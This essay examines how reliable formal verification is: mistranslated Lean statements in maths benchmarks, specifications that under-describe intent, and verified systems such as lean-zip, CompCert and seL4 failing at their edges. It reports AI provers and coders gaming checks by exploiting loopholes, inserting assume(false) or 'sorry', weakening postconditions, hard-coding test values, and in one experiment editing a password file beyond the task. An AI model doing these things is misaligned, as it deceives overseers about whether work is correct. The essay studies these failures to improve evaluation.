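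Deciding whether a formal statement is faulty takes mathematical judgement. ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate problems, includes a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the textbook's assumption that the vector space is finite-dimensional. The theorem is true without it, because the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, supplies the required subspace in any vector space. The omission has been described as a fault on the grounds that the theorem needs the assumption, but it only makes the Lean version more general than the textbook's.

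Experts who translate theorems by hand also make mistakes. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 recent papers from a leading journal. They reviewed each one in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in the Lean statements for 11 papers (22 percent). For seven more, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption and was false as printed. One theorem omitted the requirement that a certain quantity be at least 2. If it is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the inequality fails. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and specialists would have filled them in without noticing.

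The 22 percent is striking because the team included experienced Lean users and 36 of the 50 statements were in the easiest of five categories. The figure applies to the statements as they stood after human review but before the AI audit. The team fixed every mistake it knew of before releasing the dataset, and nobody had reported another by the time the paper appeared.

For Formal Conjectures, the best figure comes from an audit of a fixed set of 100 statements. Firsching and colleagues combined the repository's record of corrections with manual and AI-assisted checks, and found 14 that did not match their sources:

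- Seven had small changes in meaning that left the problem at least as hard.
- Four were impossible to prove as written.
- Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial proof.

They treat 14 percent as a lower bound. Only half of the 100 were research results, and the rest were mostly simple tests of definitions, so the rate for research mathematics could well be higher. Browning and colleagues counted 511 merged corrections in the repository by 2 October 2026, against 3,604 statements. That ratio is also about 14 percent, probably by coincidence, because one statement can need several corrections and nobody can count the errors that remain.

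FrontierMath Erdős, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for AI systems to prove or disprove in Lean. The Lean statements for 50 came from Formal Conjectures, and where the repository had several versions of a problem, he picked the one that represented it best. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and he reviewed each translation. When a problem was not well posed, he chose the question that best captured its spirit. Few people are better placed to make these judgements, but Adamczewski and Bloom give no error rate for the statements, describe no second reviewer, and don't say whether Bloom examined the 50 existing statements as closely as the 18 new ones.

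### How faithful AI translations are

There is less evidence on statements translated by AI systems, partly because someone has to read each translation to judge it. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Lean experts sorted the failures of three AI translators by hand. They sensibly put translations that did not compile in a separate category, since compile errors, unlike misformalisations, are obvious. Wrong or incomplete statements accounted for 57 percent of the failures of one specialised translator, Kimina's, and under 7 percent of those of OpenAI's o4-mini. These percentages are shares of each system's failures, so they don't measure how often it failed.

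The most encouraging result comes from conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. George Tsoukalas and colleagues had a Gemini-based agent translate 492 of them into Lean. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44, and a person who reviewed all 44 found no misformalisations. This is a good sign for the rest, because a flawed statement is often easier to settle than the intended one, so flawed statements should be overrepresented among those resolved. But these conjectures mostly involve elementary operations on whole numbers, which are much easier to translate than the objects in a typical research paper.

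Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave the same 492 statements to newer models without rechecking them. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147. The tool comparator rejected the solutions to five of these, which revealed an unusual defect in their Lean statements. Adamczewski thinks at least some of the 492 are probably misformalised, but doubts that this favours one model over another.

### What a strong prover does with a flawed statement

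A small proportion of flawed statements can account for a large proportion of the apparent successes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 open problems have Lean versions with a loophole that makes them easy. A prover that solves 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 950 produces 50 accepted proofs, 80 percent of which settle the wrong question. Similarly, when Firsching and colleagues ran AlphaProof and other provers on a repository of formalised open problems and inspected the results by hand, they mostly found misformalisations.

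A prover can find a loophole without looking for one, because its search stops at the first proof that Lean accepts, and a loophole usually gives a shorter proof than the real problem does. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely, since it rewards a prover for exploiting a flawed statement just as it does for exploiting a bug in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point to at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on such a bug.

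Greater skill also lets a prover use loopholes that a weaker one would miss. In the example above, a better prover might solve all 50 flawed problems and 200 of the others. Only a fifth of its proofs would then be misleading, but there would be more misleading proofs than before, and they would be harder to pick out. Reviewers also have to decide what a proof has settled when the original problem was unclear. AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine statements from seven Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom judged that it had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven problems.

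### When easy proofs expose bad statements

Provers' tendency to find loopholes also makes them useful for checking formal statements. If a prover finds a three-line proof of a problem that has been open for decades, the Lean statement is probably wrong. For this reason, Formal Conjectures' maintainers run AlphaProof on new submissions and regularly look for proofs and disproofs of existing statements. More than a third of the repository consists of simple facts that test whether the definitions behave as they should. Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors that finding an easy proof or disproof would be "a wonderful outcome".

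In Erdős Problem 918, for example, the task is to find an enormous infinite graph that needs an enormous number of colours if linked vertices must have different ones, but whose smaller parts need far fewer. Published versions differ on whether each part of a certain size must need at most ℵ₀ colours, where ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite number, or exactly ℵ₀. Commenters on Bloom's website noticed that "exactly" makes the problem trivial, since a part with no lines between its vertices needs only one colour. AlphaProof found a trivial solution even under a stricter reading, in which a part has to keep all the lines between its vertices. The two discoveries showed that "at most" was the version to use.

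In the audit of 100 statements, an easy proof could expose at most two of the 14 unfaithful ones. A disproof might expose some of the four that were impossible to prove, but if the prover fails to find one, the problem just looks hard. Proof attempts would give no sign that the seven statements at least as hard as the originals were unfaithful. This suggests that the method works best on the loopholes that would most damage a benchmark, and that it can miss a statement that merely differs from the intended one.

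An easy proof is also becoming a less reliable sign of misformalisation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, including five that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved in Epoch's own attempts. One of the five was the Erdős–Sós conjecture, open since 1962, whose proof Adamczewski and Bloom call "surprisingly short and elegant". A reviewer who treated every short proof of a famous problem as a sign of misformalisation would have suspected this one. Bloom instead worked through the arguments and wrote informal explanations of all five, which is a much better test of whether a proof is about the intended problem.

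For famous problems, people can also agree on the Lean statement before anyone claims a proof. Jason Rute argued for this in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), another Lean community discussion, but warned that the agreed statement could be wrong. The Formal Conjectures repository has since served this purpose. When Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the repository.

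An ordinary lemma in a new paper has no such statement prepared in advance. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow said that even with an honest and helpful author, the average referee would find it very hard to make sure that the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper. He suggested starting with famous theorems and setting that problem aside for now.

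## AI-written programs with proofs, and what their specifications leave out

Experts agreed in advance on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but almost no program comes with such a statement. Somebody has to write a specification, and increasingly the same AI system writes the specification, the program and the proof.

### How a program gets a proof

The specification of a single function usually has a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what must then be true of the output. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that removes the item at position k from a list. Positions start at 0, so the precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition is that the result is one item shorter, the items before position k are unchanged, and the items after it have each moved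 one position earlier.

Loops are harder, because a loop can run any number of times and a proof can't follow every run separately. Floyd's method of attaching claims to points in a program solves this with a loop invariant, a claim that is true when the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Take a program that finds the largest item in a list `a` of `n` whole numbers:

```
m := a[0]
i := 1
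while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
return m
```

Here `m` is the largest item so far and `i` is the next position to look at. Suppose the precondition is that n is at least 1, and the postcondition is that the result is at least every item. A suitable invariant is that i is between 1 and n, and m is at least every item before position i. From these, a verification tool derives a list of purely logical conditions:

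1. **The invariant holds at the start.** When i is 1, the only earlier item is a[0], and m equals a[0]. Since n is at least 1, i is between 1 and n.
2. **Each pass preserves it.** Suppose the invariant holds and i < n. If a[i] > m, the new m is a[i], which is larger than the old m and so larger than every earlier item. Otherwise m stays the same and is already at least a[i]. Either way, m is at least every item before position i + 1, and i + 1 is no more than n.
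3. **It gives the postcondition at the end.** The loop stops when i < n is false. The invariant rules out i > n, so i equals n, and m is at least every item before position n, which is the whole list.
4. **The loop stops.** The number n − i falls by 1 on each pass and can't go below 0.
5. **The program reads only items that exist.** Position 0 exists because n is at least 1, and position i exists because the program reads it only when i < n.

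If all five hold, the program meets its specification for every non-empty list. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, pass such conditions to an SMT solver, which tries to show automatically that no values could make a condition false. In Lean, a person or an AI system can prove the conditions with tactics, and the kernel checks the result. A solver needs less help, but it adds a large program to the trusted base, and a user has few options when it times out.

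### The missing clause

This proof is valid, but its postcondition also allows useless programs. If the items are signed 64-bit integers, a program can meet the postcondition by ignoring the list and always returning the largest possible value, 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. Its proof is easier because there is no loop. If the numbers have no upper limit, a program can meet the postcondition by returning the sum of the items' absolute values.

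The missing clause is that the result equals some item in the list. Proving this for the original program requires adding to the invariant that m equals some item before position i. This is true at the start, when m is a[0], and stays true because each pass either leaves m alone or sets it to a[i]. The program that returns the huge number now fails on the list [3]. The earlier clause is still needed, because a program that returns the first item would satisfy the new one. Together, the two clauses allow exactly one result for each non-empty list.

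*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of clauses to specify the repair of a real bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Matplotlib was cutting off part of some histograms because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie inside a box and at least one point to touch each side. Without the second requirement, a box a million times too wide would pass, and the histogram would be too small to see.

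### Repairing proofs from error messages

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models a fixed specification with gaps for the code and proof. A script inserted the model's answer, searched it for known ways of cheating, and ran the verifier (Dafny, Verus or Lean). If the verifier reported errors, the model received them and tried again, with up to five attempts on most tasks.

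A model working on the largest-item program might write a correct loop with an invariant that omits the claim that m equals some earlier item. Dafny would report that it couldn't prove the postcondition, even though the program is correct. The model could then add the claim and pass verification. Bursuc and colleagues found that models write the code easily and have more trouble with the invariants and tactics.

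Other benchmarks also require the model to write the specification. In *CLEVER* (2025), the model reads a description in ordinary language, writes a specification, and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters ran newer AI agents on the same tasks. *VeriContest* (2026) uses problems from programming competitions.

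| Tasks | Source | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 in Lean | Ye and colleagues | OpenAI's o3, one attempt | Code 72.6%, specification 52.3%, proof 4.9% |
| 2,334 in Dafny | Bursuc and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | Code and proof 67.5% (82.2% for at least one of nine models) |
| 2,166 in Verus | Bursuc and colleagues | GPT-5 | Code and proof 30.9% (44.3% for at least one of nine) |
| 2,361 in Lean | Bursuc and colleagues | GPT-5 | Code and proof 17.9% (26.8% for at least one of nine) |
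| 161 in Lean | Sosso and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent | Specification, code and proofs 36.6% |
| 1,006 in Verus | *VeriContest* | GPT-5.5 | Code 97.5%, specification 57.2%, proof 13.8%, all three 6.8% |
| 500 software issues, three verifiers | Ma and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, with a correct specification supplied | Code and proof 93.6% to 95.0% |

These scores depend heavily on how much help and time the model gets. In the original CLEVER evaluation, older models with a limit of ten minutes completed 1 of 161 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 with tools for searching Lean's library and viewing the state of a proof. Faults in the benchmark were the main reason it did not complete more. When Sosso and colleagues accepted any reasonable reading of the description, Claude produced a specification, program and proof for 151 of the 157 tasks that could be completed. The agents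 themselves judged which readings were reasonable, though the researchers inspected Claude's judgements.

### Passing tests without a proof

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues measured how often a model could prove the correctness of programs that had passed their tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for VERINA's 189 tasks, and 142 passed. It proved 29 of these correct. For each of the other 113, it found neither a proof nor a counterexample in up to 50 attempts. On VeriBench, a set of 153 Lean tasks, 60 programs passed the tests and Claude proved one correct.

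These figures don't show that the unproved programs are wrong, and the model found no counterexamples to them. They also make proving look harder than it is, because the researchers limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for a long proof. When run as an agent with better tools, the same model proved 104 programs correct against CLEVER's references.

Still, tests miss bugs. If a bug affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. For nearly a decade, Java's standard binary search had a bug that appeared only in very large arrays, where adding two positions gave a number too big for its integer type. A proof would have caught this only if its model of arithmetic included that limit. Dafny's ordinary integers have no limit, whereas Verus requires users to prove that numbers stay in range.

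Ma and colleagues looked for missed bugs in Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 500 real software issues. Claude's patches passed the hidden tests on 425 of them. AI auditors then wrote new tests and found that 134 of those 425 patches, about 32 percent, behaved differently from the official patch on some inputs. The paper reports 26.8 percent, which is the share of all 500 issues. Some of the 134 patches may be acceptable, because an issue can allow behaviours other than the official patch's.

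### The gap between intention and specification

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe intentions and specifications as sets of programs. Let U be the set of programs that the user would accept, and ⟦S⟧ the set of programs that satisfy the specification S. Then S is underspecified when ⟦S⟧ contains programs outside U, and too strict when ⟦S⟧ excludes members of U. A specification can have both faults at once. Here are four attempts at specifying the largest-item program:

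| Specification | Programs in ⟦S⟧ | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| For a non-empty list, the result is at least every item | The intended ones, and others such as the one that always returns a huge number | Underspecified |
| For a non-empty list, the result is the largest item, and for an empty list it is 0 | The intended ones, except any that report an error for an empty list | Too strict, if the user would accept an error |
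| For a non-empty list, the result equals some item and is larger than every item | None | Impossible to satisfy |
| For a list with fewer than 0 items, the result is the largest item | Every program | Vacuous |

The last row shows that a stronger precondition makes a specification weaker, because the program has fewer inputs to handle. Ye and colleagues give a milder case, in which a model writes a precondition that k, the index of the item to remove, must be smaller than the list's length minus one. The specification doesn't cover removing the last item, so a program that crashes on that input can still pass.

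A proof establishes that a program belongs to ⟦S⟧. This guarantees that the program belongs to U only if everything in ⟦S⟧ is also in U, and no proof can establish that, because U exists only in the user's mind. Councilman and colleagues note that we can't directly test whether a program is in U, and that an algorithm may not even be able to list U's members. Further proofs about the program don't help, since each one relates it to another formal statement. When Bursuc and colleagues gave models the ordinary description of a task along with its specification, the models' scores did not improve significantly, which makes sense because the verifier only checks whether the program is in ⟦S⟧.

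Councilman and colleagues expect a good specification to include all of U and some unwanted programs, because people leave out details they take for granted. For example, a request to create a file at a certain location omits the file's contents, its owner and who may read it. In their experiments, a model asked to lock a user's password edited the system's password file directly. This locked the password but also changed the rules for when it must be reset, which the task had not mentioned.

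Ye and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it admits only correct programs and "complete" if it admits every correct program. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.

### When the model writes the specification too

Ma and colleagues tested whether a model writes better programs when it also writes its own specification. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0 percent of the issues without writing a specification. When it wrote one and checked its program against it, the pass rate was 83.8 to 85.6 percent, depending on the verifier. Requiring a proof changed these rates by at most 1.6 points, so the proofs themselves don't explain why specifications made so little difference.

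The specifications were the weak point. The researchers had Claude write them from the issues alone, and AI auditors accepted only 46 to 61 percent. The most common fault, found in 37 to 52 percent, was covering too little of what the issue required. For example, a specification might describe changes to two functions when the repair needs changes to three. Only 11 to 16 percent contradicted the intended behaviour. These results mostly fit the expectation that specifications are more often too loose than too strict. When Claude's patch passed the hidden tests, its specification still failed the audit about half the time.

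When models were given a correct specification, the pass rate rose to between 94.0 and 96.2 percent. But the AI agent that prepared these specifications had seen the official patch and the hidden tests, and had adjusted each specification so that a program satisfying it would pass. The specifications may therefore have contained information that the issue did not. A version in structured English raised the pass rate further, to 97.8 percent, which suggests that models benefited from knowing what people wanted, whether or not it was written in a formal language.

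The advantage of the formal versions was in checking the result. Nearly all the programs written from them that passed the tests also passed verification, whereas auditors found that many of the passing programs written from the English version differed from the official patch. These results are hard to compare directly, because the verifier checked programs against the specification and the auditors checked them against the patch.

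Models do much better on small functions. Sosso and colleagues report that Claude wrote at least one valid specification for 159 of CLEVER's 161 tasks, but that 80 of the human-written reference specifications contained arguable errors. The CLEVER team accepted every finding. Fifteen of the 80 used "and" where they needed "if … then". In the largest-item example, this mistake would produce "for every position k, k is less than n and a[k] is at most m". No program can satisfy that, because some numbers k are not less than n.

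Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of them, and was more likely to do so when the flaw had weakened the specification. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them, so any two that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences, and the benchmark counted both as successes.

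A specification can also restate the code. If it requires the result to equal whatever the program returns, the proof is trivial and any bug in the program becomes a requirement. *CLEVER* uses reference specifications that a computer can't run as programs, so a model can't copy them as its answer. Ye and colleagues require a proof against the reference specification for the same reason. They also checked specifications that models wrote when given the correct program, and found no copied code. But their instructions had discouraged copying, so this is little evidence of what models do without such instructions.

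Benchmarks that reward verification alone can favour weak specifications. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) points out that a more complete specification can be harder to verify, because the model has more to prove. Consistent with this, Bursuc and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 17.9 percent of their main set of Lean tasks, but 38.0 percent of a separate set of 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the weaker specifications may not explain the whole gap.

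### Passing by cheating

A model can also get past a verifier without proving what the user asked for. Bursuc and colleagues built their checks around known tricks and others that they saw models use in the experiments. Two are especially direct:

- **Assuming the answer.** In Dafny or Verus, the command `assume(false)` tells the verifier to accept a contradiction at that point in the program, from which every later condition follows. The simplest equivalent in Lean is "sorry".
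- **Weakening the postcondition.** A model that can edit the specification can replace the postcondition with `ensures true`, which every program satisfies.

The researchers rejected answers that used the first trick and prevented models from editing the specification. They also watched for models opening a comment in one gap and closing it in another, which would make the verifier ignore the specification in between, but this never happened. They don't report how often each kind of cheating happened.

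These checks can't catch a program that exploits an already weak specification. When the researchers inspected a random sample of successful answers, about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 percent had specifications that an AI system had translated poorly from another language. Models had given trivial solutions to some of the weak specifications, but those solutions did exactly what the specifications required, so it would be wrong to call this cheating.

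Unproved assumptions also have legitimate uses. A repair to a large program may call hundreds of existing functions, and proving them all correct would take too long. Ma and colleagues instead add axioms describing what those functions do, then run the real functions on many inputs to look for violations. A model could abuse this method by writing an axiom about the new code it is supposed to prove correct. The auditors checked for this and found false or improper axioms in 5 percent of Claude's specifications for one verifier and under 1 percent for the other two.

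### De Moura and Lahiri

Leonardo de Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* makes an optimistic case for verified AI software. AI systems already write 25 to 30 percent of new code at Google and Microsoft, and people can't review it all carefully. Tests are a poor substitute because a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. He claims that a C compiler written by Claude does this by hard-coding values that its tests expect. "A proof cannot be gamed," he writes, because it covers every input. Like Kleppmann, he expects AI to make proofs easy to produce, so that writing specifications becomes the main work.

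His claim about gaming holds for a fixed specification and a sound checker, but a model can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out. In one of his own examples, an AI system rewrites an encryption library and introduces a branch that depends on the secret key, so an attacker could learn about the key by timing the program. He says a proof that the running time doesn't depend on the key would catch this at once. That is true, but someone has to think to require that proof, because a proof that the library encrypts and decrypts correctly would miss the leak.

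Lahiri argues that the main bottleneck is checking whether a specification is right, because only the user can say what they meant. He thinks some projects may need only a few tests on the points people are most likely to misunderstand, while others need a proof. He also has evidence that models can write useful partial specifications. Model-written postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs in a collection of real bugs from Java projects.

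De Moura and Lahiri agree that specifications will matter more as proofs become easier to produce, but they disagree about what limits verification now. De Moura thinks a specification is easier to write than an efficient program, and expects the main limit to be the quality of the verification tools. The benchmarks support him on competition problems and Lahiri on software issues. In *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 had far more trouble with proofs than with specifications. Competition problems usually have precise descriptions and require difficult algorithms. For the software issues that Ma and colleagues studied, Claude could nearly always write a program and proof from a correct specification, but often couldn't write that specification itself. Most commercial programming is probably more like those issues, which favours Lahiri's view.

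For some programs, De Moura has a good answer, which is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. An AI system can then prove that the two always give the same result. To find the largest item in a list, the slow program could compare each item with all the others and return one that is at least as large as the rest. This approach works well for sorting, compression and much of mathematics, but few bug reports include a slow program that already does what the user wants.

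## What runs underneath a verified program

Even a program with a perfect specification and a valid proof can fail when it runs. As Barwise argued, the proof is about a mathematical model, and the machine that runs the program may not match that model.

Take the program that finds the largest item in a list. Its proof treats `a[i] > m` as a comparison of two whole numbers. For the user to see the right answer, several other things have to work:

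- The compiler has to translate the program into machine code correctly. If it confused signed and unsigned numbers, −1 could count as 4,294,967,295, and the program would return −1 for the list [−1, 3].
- The runtime library, which does routine jobs such as reserving memory, has to do them correctly. If it reserved too little memory for the list, items could overwrite other data.
- The operating system has to supply the right file and let the program finish.
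- The chip has to do what its manual describes. A proof about exact numbers doesn't cover a chip that rounds them, which is also a problem for verifiers of neural networks.
- There has to be enough memory and time. Many models set no limit on memory and ignore time, so their proofs don't rule out a crash when memory runs out, or a secret leaking through how long a calculation takes.
- The code that connects the program to the world has to pass on the right data. If it drops the last line of a file, the program will correctly find the largest of the wrong numbers.

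### lean-zip

Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into a Lean library called lean-zip. According to De Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about the code. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress.

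The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. De Moura explains that the size limit came from the way Claude built the proof. Lean's developers have presented a later version in which the caller sets the limit.

The theorem is a strong guarantee against losing data, but it would also hold for a "compressor" and decompressor that both return their input unchanged. The evidence that lean-zip makes files smaller, in a format other programs can read, has to come from zlib's tests and the library's other theorems.

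The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, but a decompressor often receives files from other programs, some of them malicious. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes writing a decompressor from the format's written standard alone and finding cases the standard leaves open, although De Moura calls it clean. The theorem can't settle how to handle a file that lean-zip's compressor never produces.

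### 105 million attempts to break it

*Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it fails. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide the verification from the Claude agent doing the testing. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files based on known weaknesses in zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found an overflow in Lean's runtime library and a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which opens ZIP files.

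The overflow was in the code that reserves memory for an array. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The largest 64-bit number is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 1 to it wraps around to 0. If a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserved just 23 bytes, then allowed a far larger read into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean at the time.

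The archive reader crashed because it allocated memory for whatever size a ZIP file declared for its contents, without checking it. A 156-byte file could declare a size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and the program would run out of memory. The ordinary unzip program first compares the declared size with the real size of the file. This check would have prevented both failures in lean-zip, since the overflow also happened only when an absurd size reached the runtime.

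On 14 April 2026, Lean's developers released Lean 4.29.1 and 4.28.1, which fixed the overflow. They also added checks so that similar mistakes would crash the program instead of corrupting its memory.

### Whether the proof failed

Several commenters on Hacker News objected to the blog post's title, because neither bug contradicted a theorem. There were no theorems about the archive reader, and the proofs didn't cover the runtime. One commenter compared the overflow to a fault in the Java runtime, which nobody would call a bug in a particular Java program. The blogger replied that it was fair to count bugs anywhere in the binary, because someone who loses their bitcoins to a buffer overflow won't be consoled to learn that it was in the runtime.

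The commenters are right about the theorem, which still holds, and right that the title wrongly suggests a soundness bug in the kernel. But Lean's developers had advertised that an AI "proved the code correct", and a user could reasonably take this to mean that a tiny file wouldn't crash the library. The objection is also weaker for the archive reader than for the runtime, because the reader is part of lean-zip and its crash is a lean-zip bug regardless of what had been proved.

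The absence of memory errors is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for verification, although the blogger treats it as a success for verification. The archive reader had no theorems, and it had no memory errors of its own either. Claude, judging the code without knowing about the proofs, credited Lean's type system. To measure what the theorems added, someone would have to fuzz an unverified decompressor written in a similarly safe language. 7ASecurity's audit (2026) of the original C library produced ten findings, all since fixed, but it can't show what the theorems added because C has far weaker protection against memory errors.

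Verifying the archive reader completely would require deciding what each ZIP file means. *ZipDiff*, a tool that accompanies a 2025 security paper, finds files that ZIP programs interpret differently. But requiring that the reader never request more bytes than the file contains would have ruled out this crash without that decision.

A program can prevent some faults only with support from the software it runs on. When *lean-zip* extracts an archive, it creates a folder and then writes files into it. Morrison's documentation warns that between these steps, an attacker with access to the computer could replace the folder with a link to another location. Preventing this requires operating-system features that Lean's standard library did not offer.

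### CompCert

Researchers had found a similar pattern in a verified compiler 15 years earlier. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions print 17 and a third prints 12, the compiler that produced the third is probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

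One of the 11 compilers tested with Csmith was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its machine code behaves as the C program should. Csmith exposed six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in its unproved front end, which reads the C program. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but CompCert's code returned false.

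Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC chip. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a number, but the model had no such limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit. The proof was correct for the model, but the model didn't match the real chip. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected these instructions, so the bugs never produced a faulty program.

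The other compilers all had bugs in the middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found none in CompCert's middle stages after about six years of processor time spent testing. This is impressive because they had designed Csmith to find bugs in those stages. Csmith did not generate programs with strings or floating-point numbers, so those features went untested. After the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover some of the number conversions that had gone wrong.

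### Three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to stay consistent when machines or networks fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools and 11 in what they call the shim layer, which connects verified code to the network and the disk.

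Many of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about that network or disk. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk. If the server crashed between the two steps, the data was lost. Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or repeat them, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one.

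One crash happened in code generated from verified code. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server listed the missing entries with a function that called itself once for each entry, which used up the memory available for such calls. The function was correct in Verdi's model, which did not include this memory limit.

IronFleet's specification didn't require it to recognise repeated requests. Suppose a customer asks a server to add $10 to her account, the reply gets lost, and her computer sends the request again. The server should add the $10 only once. IronFleet could recognise such repeats, but when the researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they already knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness left repeated requests to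 the application.

A bug in IronFleet's build tool made it report that verification had succeeded if the solver that checks the logical conditions crashed, even when the program asserted something false. The solver supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for protocol errors and found none. In a sample of one year's bug reports from four unverified systems, 12 of the 555 bugs were protocol errors, with at least one in each system. The verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features, so the researchers don't compare total bug counts. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list post, objects that the fair comparison is with other methods given the same resources. The study doesn't allow that comparison,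 but it does show that the proofs worked for the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, and that most of the remaining bugs were in the ordinary code around them.

### What seL4's developers assume

The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system core, publish a list of what their proofs take for granted. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, it includes:

- about 340 lines of assembly code for each type of chip, which handle entry to the kernel and direct access to hardware
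- about 1,200 lines that start the system
- correct hardware, and correct management of the caches that speed up access to memory
- devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, which the proof assumes are absent or well behaved

The proof that secrets don't leak is also limited to the channels in the model, which don't include timing. For example, a program that knows a secret could signal it to another program by varying how long it uses the processor.

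The developers argue that a list like this helps because people can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. The hardest assumption to inspect involves how the chip translates memory addresses. The kernel controls this translation, which also affects the kernel's own access to memory. The developers worked out what the kernel must do to keep this safe and proved that it does so, but the proof can't confirm that they identified every necessary condition.

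If their assumptions hold, seL4's proofs rule out whole classes of faults in the verified code, including buffer overflows and memory leaks. The developers advise anyone worried about the proofs to worry about those assumptions before the proof checker.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

A phone joining a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2 exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key private and confirms the identity of both devices. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on it called KRACK:

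1. The access point sends the third message. The phone installs the key, replies with the fourth message, and starts numbering its encrypted packets.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point assumes that the third one got lost and sends it again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and restarts its numbering.
4. New packets now have the same key and numbers as old ones, so the phone encrypts them in the same way.

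A simple cipher shows why this is dangerous. It encrypts a digit by adding a secret digit and keeping only the last digit of the result. If the secret digit is 7, then 3 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 2. An attacker who sees 0 and 2 knows that the second message is 2 more than the first. If she can guess that the first was 3, she can read the second without learning the 7.

Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* describes the result of the attack as a total loss of the privacy that WPA2 was meant to provide. Yet both proved properties still held. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the attack doesn't reveal the key or let anyone impersonate either device during the handshake. The proofs did not model when a device should install the key.

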